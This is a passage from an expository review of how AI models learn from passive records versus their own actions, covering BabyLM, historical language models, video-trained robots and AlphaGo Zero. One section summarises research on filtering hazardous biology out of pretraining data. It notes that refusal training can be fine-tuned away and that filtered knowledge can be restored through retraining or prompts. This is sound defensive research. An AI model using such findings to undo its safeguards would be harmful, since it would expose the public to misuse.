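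GPT-BERT also has an advantage over a child, who hears a sentence from beginning to end. During training, it often fills in a missing word using the words on both sides. GPT-2, an older design that only predicts the next word, scored 75 per cent after 100 million words. Llama 2 also predicts the next word, so part of the small models' success against it may come from this difference in training.

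### Where the small models still fail

Models trained on this little text do much worse on some rarer constructions that linguists care about. For example, to turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front. A learner who had only noticed that questions start with the first "is" or "can" would produce "Is the dog that barking can swim?" Choosing the right word to move requires some grasp of how the sentence divides into parts.

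Bazin and colleagues report that networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children did not learn the rule based on sentence structure. In another study, GPT-2 models were hardly better than chance at forming questions, and increasing their training text from 10 to 50 million words did not help. Bazin and colleagues cite estimates that children reach adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

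This looks more like a missing ability than a missing fact, since several times as much text of the same kind made no difference, though an even larger amount might help. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children could not settle on the right grammar from what they hear without some inborn knowledge of language. Some researchers have claimed that language models refute him. Bazin and colleagues reply that models trained on a child's amount of text have not done so, but that the models' failures do not prove him right either.

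Smaller models can still learn subtle patterns. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (2025) tested models from the 2024 round on various constructions, which are word patterns with their own meaning, as in "the sooner, the better". The models learned many of them, including some that look the same as other constructions. Models that represented constructions better also did better on the challenge's own tests, but this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

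The source of the text has mattered little. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words got the same BLiMP score whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Other comparisons in the review favoured one kind of text or the other, with no consistent pattern. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn differently. A child can use a speaker's gestures and the objects in the room to understand a conversation, which a model can't get from a transcript.

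### Adding pictures or a teacher

The second round of the challenge also let teams train on pictures with captions, as long as the text stayed within 100 million words. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that no entry with pictures beat the models the organisers had built for comparison. They also note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although researchers have linked sight to faster learning.

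The third round allows a rough comparison between models trained with pictures and models trained on text alone. On language tasks, the organisers' two models with pictures scored 54.7 and 55.8, their text-only GPT-2 model scored 55.4, and their text-only GPT-BERT models scored up to 63. The comparison is rough because the models' designs differed and captions took up half the picture models' word limit, replacing stories and conversation. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) also say in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the picture data they supplied, which another network had already processed, may have limited how well entries performed. A model in one paper at the accompanying workshop beat the organisers' picture models by controlling, word by word, how much it relied on the picture.

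In the same round, the organisers let small models learn from their own attempts at writing. In the organisers' version, a GPT-2 model continued a passage and a larger model, Llama 3.1, corrected the continuation. The small model then trained on the correction and learned to prefer it to its own text. The winning team's model continued stories, Llama scored them for coherence, readability and creativity, and the team used reinforcement learning to raise the scores.

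| Model, with at most 100 million words | Language tasks | Resemblance to people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, corrected by a teacher | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| Winning entry with a teacher | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| Best GPT-BERT, text only | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

The middle column of scores includes how well a model's predictions match the time people spend reading each word. Corrections made GPT-2 resemble people slightly more but slightly lowered its score on language tasks. A better design for learning from plain text helped far more than a teacher model did, even though the teacher had learned from vastly more text than the student model.

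These results count against the idea that interaction of any kind makes a language learner much more efficient. But only four teams entered models that learned from a teacher, and few of the tests measure conversation, where feedback might help most. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (Salhan, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that targeted training with a teacher improved the quality of a small model's dialogue, but that varying how the teacher wrote its replies to suit the model added little.

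The pupils also could find out only what the teacher preferred. But a child who asks for the red cup and gets the blue one learns something about words from the result, without needing a teacher to grade her sentence.

For the fourth round, the organisers dropped the separate contests for models trained with pictures and models trained with a teacher. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues explain in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) that too few teams had entered, that no entry with a teacher had beaten the text-only entries, and that no entry with pictures had beaten the organisers' models. Teams may still use pictures or a teacher. The round ends with a workshop in late October 2026.

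### An ability that seems to need more text

The organisers of the third round wanted to test models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, as people commonly do with large models. They dropped the plan because models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from such examples. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the internal mechanism for this, which finds an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continues it in the same way, develops only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

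The inability to learn from a prompt is the clearest case of a model lacking an ability because it was trained on a small amount of text. It also makes other gaps harder to fill, since putting missing information in the prompt helps such a model much less.

Models trained on 100 million words may need more training rather than more new text. Ten passes through that text amount to a billion words of training, which is still below that range. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing a model trained on 5 billion different words with one that went through 100 million words 50 times.

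### One child's view

Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a model on a more realistic record of what a child sees when someone speaks than captioned pictures provide. The record was about 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head, with transcripts of what people said to him. The model learned to match words with the scenes that appeared at about the same time, with no built-in knowledge of which word named which thing.

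The model learned to pick out the right picture for many common nouns, often well above chance. It could also do this, less reliably, for some of these words when the pictures showed objects on plain backgrounds, unlike those in the child's home. Plain backgrounds help test whether the model has linked the word to the object, because a model trained on images of a ball in only one living room might easily associate "ball" with the carpet.

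So a learner that never acted could connect words to things from a small part of one child's experience. It still learned far less about language than a two-year-old knows. The model could match words to pictures but could not hold a conversation, and recognising a ball does not require knowing that it rolls when pushed. The model also received written transcripts, so it did not have to find the words in a stream of sound, as the child did.

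The model was passive, but its data came from an active child. He turned towards things that interested him, walked up to them and picked them up, which brought them close to the camera and often into the middle of the picture. Adults also tend to name what a child is already looking at. The model benefited from the child's choices much as the passive game-playing agents benefited from another agent's exploration. A camera fixed to the ceiling of the same home could have recorded the same objects and conversations for 61 hours without such close, centred views. Training a second model on footage from a ceiling camera would show how much the child's choices contributed.

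### Text with one subject removed

Developers publish some language models for anyone to download and modify. Training such a model to refuse dangerous questions offers limited protection, because a user can train it to stop refusing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents about hazardous biology from the pretraining text.

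Their filter first ran a quick search for specialised terms to find documents that might be a problem. A trained classifier then examined those documents more closely, so the researchers could keep harmless ones that merely contained a suspicious term. They trained models from scratch on the filtered text and compared them with a similar model trained on unfiltered text.

The filtered models knew much less about hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated areas. Some of the test questions were chosen so that a model could not work out the answer from the wording of the options alone. The filtering could be this precise partly because hazardous biology has a distinctive vocabulary and makes up little of the internet. Deception would be much harder to filter out, since it appears in novels, news reports and histories of almost every subject.

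O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on text about the removed subject. This took far more training for the filtered models than for models whose developers had tried to suppress the same knowledge after pretraining, probably because suppression leaves much of the knowledge in the network, where a little training can make it usable again, while a filtered model has to learn the subject. A filtered model can still learn it, so filtering makes misuse harder but not impossible.

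The gap was much easier to overcome when the researchers put relevant information in the prompt, because the filtered models could use it. They had learned to read technical text and answer questions about it from the rest of their training data, including other biology, so they mainly lacked facts. This also limits filtering as a safeguard, because a model connected to a search engine may be able to find what its developers removed. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend combining filtering with other protections.

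The filtered models' poor results also suggest that they could not infer much of what was missing from the general biology that remained. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is black. Detailed technical knowledge includes many facts like the crow's colour, which someone has to discover by observation or experiment. But the models were small by the standards of 2026, and a more capable model might infer more from the same text.

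### Text from before a chosen year

Leaving out text written after a certain date removes something from almost every subject. Economists want models trained this way because a model trained on text about a financial crisis cannot truly forecast it. Telling a model to ignore later events is not enough. *Reading or Remembering* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which language models recalled past economic figures even when told not to use information from after a certain date.

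Researchers have therefore trained models only on older text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish from before 1918 and lists several English families, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Two recent English models have much earlier cutoffs than ChronoGPT and were trained on a larger scale. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

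Both teams measured how much later events surprise their models. If a model gives a description of an event the probability p, its surprise is

bits per byte = −log₂ p / (length of the description in bytes).

On a description 100 bytes long, a rise of 0.1 bits per byte adds 10 bits, which makes the description 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. For talkie, surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. For TypewriterLM, it rose around that model's own training cutoff, while for a modern Llama model it stayed nearly flat. A model can assign a description low probability because the event is unexpected or because the words are unfamiliar, and this measure doesn't separate the two.

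Talkie's answers about the future extend the world described in its training text. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, they describe a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a time of steamships and railways. Many well-read people in 1930 would have made similar mistakes. To judge whether passive training handicapped the model, we should compare its forecasts with theirs, not with what we know now.

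### How much of the gap is only missing facts

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie, with the same design and the same amount of computation but using text from the web. talkie scored lower than its twin on average, but the gap shrank by about half when they removed questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number skills. Both are available on talkie-lm's download page, *talkie 13b*, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

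Transcription errors in old books could explain much of the remaining gap. Software converts the scanned pages into text, and in one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* it turned the word "green" into "^reen". Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-made and human-made transcriptions of the same texts. Training on the machine-made versions was only 30 per cent as efficient as training on the human-made ones, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Learning lost to these errors isn't caused by the model's early date limit. The old text also covers a different mix of subjects.

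Luo and colleagues separated the effects of old-fashioned language from those of missing knowledge. They used HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday description, so guessing scores 25 per cent. They removed questions about modern topics, then had a modern language model rewrite some of the remaining questions as if they came from before 1800. For example, "baking cookies" became "baking biscuits at the hearth".

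| Model | Text up to | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in older style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, but the older style changed the results a good deal, helping TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 and hurting both modern models. The lead of Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, over talkie fell from 16 points to less than 2. So a historical model's apparent lack of common sense can be partly a problem of language. The rewritten questions may also have become harder or easier in other ways, and talkie has about three times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B.

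### Learning to program without having heard of computers

Using ideas that are newer than a model's training text is a harder test. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. These models did far worse than models of the same design trained on modern text, which included programs, but their results improved slowly with model size.

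All their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues suggest that this shows an understanding of inverse operations. That is possible, but a model that only tried small variations on the example could also find the right answer in 100 attempts.

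Even this modest success required learning from examples in the prompt, an ability that models trained on a child's amount of text mostly lack. Text from before 1931 contains no Python, but there is enough of it to teach a model to pick up a new pattern. Much of what talkie lacks is therefore information that someone could supply. Whether it could go on to write long programs is less certain, because a modern programmer relies on a great deal of practice as well as knowledge of the language's rules.

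### Modern text that gets in

These experiments show little if the training text already contained what the model appears to discover. Later text can get into the training data when a library records the wrong date for a document or an old book has a modern introduction. Talkie's training text was supposed to end in 1930, but the model correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and gave some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

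Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to journals and other series that started before 1913. The library's records gave the year each series began, so the filter let in much later volumes. As a result, the model learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

Asking a model about later events may reveal only a small part of such leaks. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM's two conversational versions about events from before and after its limit. The better version could explain and correctly date 6.2 per cent of the earlier events and 0.1 per cent of the later ones. The second figure is only limited reassurance, because a model that recalls so little of what it was supposed to read would probably also fail to recall most of what it read by accident.

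Modern ideas can also enter when developers turn a model into a conversation partner. Levine and colleagues used current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to converse with it. After this training, a smaller version tended to answer in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues took TypewriterLM's example answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the". This method is stricter, though a modern model still wrote some of the questions.

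### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of whether such a model can go beyond the text it was trained on. According to Levine and colleagues, he asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915. Luo and colleagues call this the Einstein test and cite a 2025 profile of Hassabis in *TIME* magazine.

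General relativity is a good choice because much of the necessary information was already in print by 1911. Physicists had special relativity and Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers had recorded a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein reasoned his way to the theory from such material without running a new experiment, and he checked it against Mercury's known drift.

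The test therefore mainly measures whether a learner with no chance to experiment can sometimes produce a deep new theory from existing records. A model that passed would not show that experiments are unnecessary. General relativity also predicts how much the sun bends starlight, and astronomers had to observe an eclipse in 1919 to check that prediction.

A failure would be much harder to interpret, since nearly every physicist of 1911 had access to the same literature and did not find the theory either. The model might also lack that literature. TypewriterLM and talkie learned mainly from English, while Einstein published in German and much of the mathematics he needed was in German, French or Italian. Papers from the Royal Society make up only 0.13 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text. Software that struggles to read a story will also do worse with equations.

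The test question must also not give away the answer. Asking the model whether gravity could be the curvature of space and time would reveal the central idea. A fairer question would describe the problems physicists knew about in 1911 without suggesting an approach, but even selecting the relevant problems relies on later knowledge.

Neither team reports having tried the test. The test would not work on talkie, because its training text includes 15 years of writing about general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest testing talkie on later inventions and discoveries, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

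The supply of old text may also limit these models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Less text survives from before 1911, so a model trained on it might fail the test simply for lack of data.

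## Robots that learn from watched video and a little practice

Yann LeCun, the computer scientist who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, argues that all the text in the world is too little to teach a machine how the world works, and that a young child takes in more data just by looking around. He wants machines to learn mainly from video. Several groups have trained robots in roughly this way, and their results help show how much a robot can learn by watching and how much it has to learn through practice.

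### Counting a child's data

LeCun's calculation starts from a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours. About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre carries one byte a second, the child receives 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A large language model might train on 10 trillion tokens. At 2 bytes each, they come to

10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes,

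so the child is ahead by a factor of nearly six.

LeCun has claimed a much larger lead. In the version that the data scientist Tho Le copied into *Model Distillation* (2025), each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and the child has seen "50 times more data" than the biggest language models. But that version puts the text at about 10¹³ bytes and the child's vision at about 10¹⁵, which is a ratio of 100. With 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, as above, the ratio would be about 58. The ratio depends on the rate per fibre, and estimates of that rate differ widely. LeCun's current claim is more modest. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he puts all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and says that a four-year-old has seen about as much. That agrees with the calculation at 2 megabytes a second, but it gives the child no lead. Some estimates of what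 the optic nerves carry are lower still, at 1 to 10 megabits a second. The child's total would then be between 0.7 and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, and the low end of that range is less than the language model's total.

A more basic objection is that bytes do not measure information. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a white wall for a minute receives 120 million bytes and learns almost nothing, while the 16-byte sentence "the stove is hot" could save her from a burn. Most of what people see is nearly identical to what they saw a moment before. LeCun replies that this repetition is useful, because a system can learn to predict a hidden part of its data only if the other parts carry information about it. That is a good reason to expect machines to learn from video, but the repetition also makes the byte count an even poorer guide to how much there is to learn.

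The volume of visual data also can't explain why children learn so well, because blind children learn a great deal without it, through touch, hearing and movement. A comment on the essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the pictures that leading AI models train on.

### Predicting the hidden parts of a video

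LeCun and his colleagues at Meta tried out his proposal on a large scale in *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake.

During training, the researchers hide parts of each video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, which together form a representation. A second network, the predictor, estimates the representation of the hidden parts. Training reduces the size of the error

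P(E(visible parts)) − Ē(full video),

counting only the hidden parts. E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that provides the correct answers. The networks could cheat by giving every video the same representation, which would make the error zero. Using a slow copy, which training does not adjust directly, helps to prevent this.

The system could have predicted the missing pixels instead, but many of them are unpredictable. Nobody can work out where each leaf on a tree will be in the wind, and a network trained to predict them will produce a blur. A representation can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a ball flying past them.

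Assran and colleagues tested what the encoder had learned by freezing it and training a small classifier on its output. On a test of recognising what a hand is doing to an object, the classifier was right 75 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on the output of three still-image networks scored between 50 and 55 per cent. The image networks were slightly better at naming objects in photographs, so training on video seems to have helped particularly with recognising movement. The comparison slightly favours the video model because its training data included clips from the same collection as the test.

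The encoder also helped predict what a cook would do next. When the video stopped one second before an action, the system's five best guesses included the right action 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged across types of action. The best earlier system scored 27.6 per cent. The new system's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead.

The researchers then connected the encoder to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. The combined model scored 84.0 per cent on PerceptionTest and 76.9 per cent on TempCompass, a test about time and movement. It scored only 44.5 per cent on MVP, which asks the same question about two very similar videos with different right answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so it can't succeed by relying on what usually happens. A model that answered each question correctly 67 per cent of the time, with independent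 errors, would get the same score.

These were the best results in 2025 for models of about 8 billion parameters. They show that training on a very large amount of video did not give a model of that size a reliable understanding of physical events.

### Sixty-two hours of a robot arm

Internet video doesn't record which changes the person behind the camera caused. Pezzulo and colleagues describe brain circuits that help animals distinguish the results of their own actions from events that would have happened anyway. V-JEPA 2 had learned which events tend to follow others, but it could not predict what would happen if a robot arm moved 5 centimetres to the left.

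To add this, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on just under 62 hours of film of a robot arm, from a public collection called Droid. Each frame came with seven numbers that gave the gripper's position, its angle and how far open it was. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action, a. From the current representation z, the gripper's state s and the action, the predictor learned to estimate the next representation:

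ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The recordings had no labels for the task or for whether it had succeeded, and they included failures.

People had moved the arm by remote control, so the data contained interventions, like the island log in which someone marked the days they pushed the needle by hand. But the model chose none of the movements, so its training was entirely passive. It first controlled a robot when the researchers tested it.

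In the tests, the system planned its movements as follows:

1. The researchers give the system a picture of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup, and the encoder computes its representation.
2. The encoder does the same for the camera's current view.
3. The system generates 800 random actions, and the predictor estimates the representation that each would lead to.
4. The system keeps the actions whose predicted results are closest to the goal and generates new actions similar to those. It repeats this ten times to settle on one action.
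5. The robot carries out the action, the camera takes a new picture, and the process starts again from step 2.

Choosing each action took 16 seconds. The system can also search for a sequence of several actions. The robot then carries out only the first before planning again.

Because the robot looks again after every movement, it can tolerate imprecise predictions. In one example, the movement the model rated best was in the right direction but about half the correct length. The robot could make up the difference on its next move, and in three reaching tasks it got to within 4 centimetres of the target.

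Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the robot recordings, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that copies recorded actions.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot data |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
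| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings and then from the whole Droid collection, so a shortage of robot data can't explain why it did worse. But the systems differ in method as well as in video training, since Octo copies demonstrated actions while V-JEPA 2 plans. To isolate the value of the video, researchers would need to train the same planner with an encoder that hadn't been trained on any.

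The amount of video did not determine the results. Cosmos, a model that generates video, had trained on 20 million hours of it before the researchers trained it further on Droid. It reached the target position in 80 per cent of attempts but never picked up an object and placed it. Generating pictures is slow, so Cosmos took four minutes to choose an action even though it considered only 80 possibilities at a time, and it might have done better with 800.

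The table also shows that the system succeeded more often at placing the box than at grasping alone, even though the robot has to grasp the box before it can place it. With only 20 attempts per task, chance may explain part of this. The researchers also gave the robot more help with the longer task by showing it a picture of the object in the gripper and another of the object near its destination before the final goal.

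The robot needed those extra pictures because it could not plan far ahead. Prediction errors build up over a long sequence of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position. If the robot's base was out of view, the model could not always infer how the arm's movements corresponded to directions in the picture. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

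### Larger models and better representations

Meta's next system needs only one picture of the goal. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) again kept a video encoder fixed, this time a newer version. They trained predictors on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 kinds of robot, over 100 times as much data as V-JEPA 2 had. The largest predictor has 8 billion parameters, up from 300 million.

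Across predictors of different sizes, the prediction error L on new recordings followed a regular curve as the amount of computation used in training, C, increased:

L(C) = A · C^(α − γ ln C) + E

The researchers fitted A, α, γ and E to their results, where E is the error that would remain no matter how much computation they used. Predictors with lower error also controlled robots more successfully, so developers can estimate from recordings alone whether a larger model is worth training.

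Planning from a single picture of the goal is hard because the robot may first have to make the scene look less like the picture. If the picture shows a cup on a shelf with the gripper beside it, a gripper that is already near the shelf has to move away to fetch the cup. A planner that always chooses the move that brings the view closer to the picture will keep the gripper where it is. In a simulated kitchen, only predictors with at least 2 billion parameters and a large amount of training solved tasks that required both handling an object and planning this kind of detour.

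Size also affected how the robot held things. Smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while those with 2 billion parameters or more kept it closed. All the models learned from the same recordings and none had practiced holding objects, so lack of practice doesn't explain the difference.

A different kind of representation can also help. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that makes its predictions in terms of separate objects. It succeeded in 86.1 per cent of attempts at a set of robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for V-JEPA 2.1. On tasks that required placing an object, it succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts and V-JEPA 2.1 in none. *Slot-JEPA*'s system also learned how the arm moves from Droid recordings, so V-JEPA 2.1's failure at placing objects is little evidence of a limit on passive data. The networks trained on planetary orbits had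 similarly improved when researchers changed how positions were encoded.

### Watching people's hands

Recordings of robots are expensive, because someone usually has to operate the robot. But people handle objects all day, and a head-mounted camera can record them. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) on 20,854 hours of such video. A VLA takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "Fold the T-shirt", and produces movements.

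The video contained no numerical record of the movements, so the researchers used software to estimate the position of each person's wrist and fingers in every frame. They converted these estimates into movements of a robot hand with 22 joints. The model learned to predict the movements from the images, as in behaviour cloning. It then trained on recordings, usually 100 per task, of the robot doing the tasks it would face.

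With 1,000 hours of human video, the robot's average score for completing five difficult tasks, including drawing liquid into a syringe, was 0.30 out of 1. With 20,000 hours it was 0.71. The amount of robot data stayed the same, so the improvement came from the video, at a rate of nearly 0.1 for each doubling. The error in predicting people's movements fell just as steadily:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

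Zheng and colleagues define D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible. If D is in thousands of hours, the error falls plausibly from 0.024 to 0.015. Even then, the trend must eventually flatten, because the formula reaches zero error at about 3 million hours.

The robot did poorly on every task when the researchers left out the estimated finger movements and kept only those of the wrist. It often held tools too loosely or closed its hand too early. The model had still seen the fingers in the film, so images alone were a poor substitute for a record of what the fingers did.

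Some robot data was necessary too. Zheng and colleagues added a middle stage of training on about 50 hours of data from people and 4 hours from the robot, doing similar things at a table. After this stage, a model could learn a new task from a single robot recording and 100 human ones. It scored 0.88 at folding a shirt and 0.55 at unscrewing bottles. Models trained without the large collection of human video, or without the middle stage, failed.

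For the same amount of recording time, human video can be better training data than robot movement. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a robot that learned to serve bread from 30 minutes of human video succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the same kind of model trained on 30 minutes of remote-controlled robot movement. People move more smoothly than a robot under remote control, pause less and vary their movements more. The comparison covers only one task, and both sources are passive, since the learner did not choose what to do in either case.

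Human video can also teach behaviour that polished robot recordings leave out, such as retrying a failed grasp. *VLA-JEPA* (2026) compares a model pretrained on video of people with two well-known VLAs, π0 and π0.5. When either VLA failed to grasp an object, it didn't open the gripper and try again, because its training data contained no second attempts. The model pretrained on human video did try again, since people often fumble and regrasp. Retrying didn't guarantee success, and on a banana-picking task the model did no better than π0.5, with a success rate of about 50 per cent.

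Researchers can also start from a model that generates video. VLAs usually build on models trained with text and still images, which can identify a shoelace but haven't learned how one moves as it comes undone. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) built DreamZero by taking a video generator with 14 billion parameters and training it on about 500 hours of robot recordings to predict future images and the robot's actions together. In effect, DreamZero generates a video of the task going well and works out which movements would produce it. After each short burst of movement, it replaces the predicted images with real camera images, which stops errors from accumulating.

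In new places and on new tasks, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress on average as the best VLAs. As with the passive game-playing agents, it learned more from varied recordings than from the same number of hours of repeated demonstrations. It could also learn from video with no record of actions. Watching 12 minutes of people, or 20 minutes of another kind of robot, raised its score on unfamiliar tasks by over 42 per cent in relative terms. It could use this video because its 500 hours of robot data had already taught it how images relate to movements.

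### A robot that learns from its own attempts

All these robots acted only after their training was over. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has trained one that learns from the results of its own attempts. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a VLA that had learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. They trained it further on demonstrations of one task, such as folding laundry, and then had it attempt the task hundreds of times.

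People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator took over to correct a mistake. From these results, a second network learned to estimate V, the negative of the number of steps left before the robot would succeed, with a large penalty if it was going to fail. Comparing estimates at two moments shows whether the actions in between helped:

advantage = rewards in between + V(later) − V(earlier)

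The robot loses one point for every step. Suppose the network predicts that the robot needs 100 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot is ten steps ahead of schedule. If the robot instead drops the shirt and the estimate rises to 120 steps, the advantage is −10 − 120 + 100 = −30.

The VLA then trains on all the recorded actions, each labeled by whether its advantage was high enough to count as positive. When the robot performs a task, the label is always set to positive, so the model produces the kind of action that has gone better than expected. Unlike an expert's demonstrations, this data includes the robot's own mistakes and what they led to.

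Practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour on both espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate. The robot also practised an easier task, folding T-shirts and shorts, in two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections from operators. Its success rate passed 90 per cent after the first round, and by the end of the second it completed 50 per cent more items per hour.

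Assembling boxes took more practice. Each round had 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which an operator could step in. The robot completed fewer boxes per hour after the first round than before it, but twice as many after the second. Practice could also correct a specific error. The researchers laid out a shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97 per cent of the time.

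How the robot learned from its attempts mattered as much as having them. Amin and colleagues gave the same data to two older reinforcement learning methods, and neither did much better than the model that had only copied demonstrations. They believe the shared data gave the older methods a slight advantage, because it included attempts by a robot that was already improving. The Atari experiments suggest that it could also have put them at a disadvantage, because they were learning from another learner's attempts and could not test their own mistakes.

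The robot relied heavily on people, who judged the results, reset the scene after each attempt and sometimes took over. It explored little, mostly trying small variations on what it already did. That works when demonstrations have already brought a robot close to success, but it would be a slow way to learn to fold a shirt from scratch.

### How much practice the robots needed

| System | Video of people or from the internet | Robot recordings used in training | Learning from its own attempts |
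|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 with robot data | over 1 million hours | under 62 hours | none |
| EgoScale | 20,854 hours, plus about 50 in the middle stage | about 4 hours, plus up to 100 recordings per task | none |
| DreamZero | web-scale video | about 500 hours | none |
| π∗0.6 | web images and text | tens of thousands of hours | 600 to 1,920 attempts per task |

From watching video, the robots learned how things move and a wide range of human skills, including how to recover from a fumble. To use this knowledge, they also needed data that linked movements to their results. A few hours to a few hundred hours of it were enough for simple tasks or for adapting a well-trained model, and the data could come from people or other robots. DreamZero adapted to a new robot after only 30 minutes of recordings of that robot handling things freely.

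Practice made a competent robot faster and more reliable. If no attempt ran past its time limit, the T-shirt robot practised for at most 33 hours and the box-folding robot for at most 320. Even 320 hours is no more than about 3 per cent of the total length of the earlier demonstrations. But each figure is for a single task, and the robot improved at tasks it had practised. Amin and colleagues compared it with the same model before practice, so an equal number of extra demonstrations might have produced some of the same gains. The robots that had watched the most video did not practise at all, so it is unknown how many attempts they would need to become as reliable.

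## Language models that go on to learn by acting

Like the shirt-folding robot, the leading language models of 2026 learn first from records and then from their own attempts. Many researchers expected much from the second stage because of what had happened in the board game Go.

### A Go program that learned only from itself

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, began by learning to predict the moves of human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was trained without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

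For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives each possible move a probability, p, and estimates who will win, v. Before choosing a move, the program looks ahead with 1,600 short simulations and spends more of them on moves that seem to lead to good positions. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The search then recommends that move with a probability, π, of 75 per cent, and training pushes the network's 10 per cent up towards 75. Training also pushes v towards the game's actual result, z. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, it minimises

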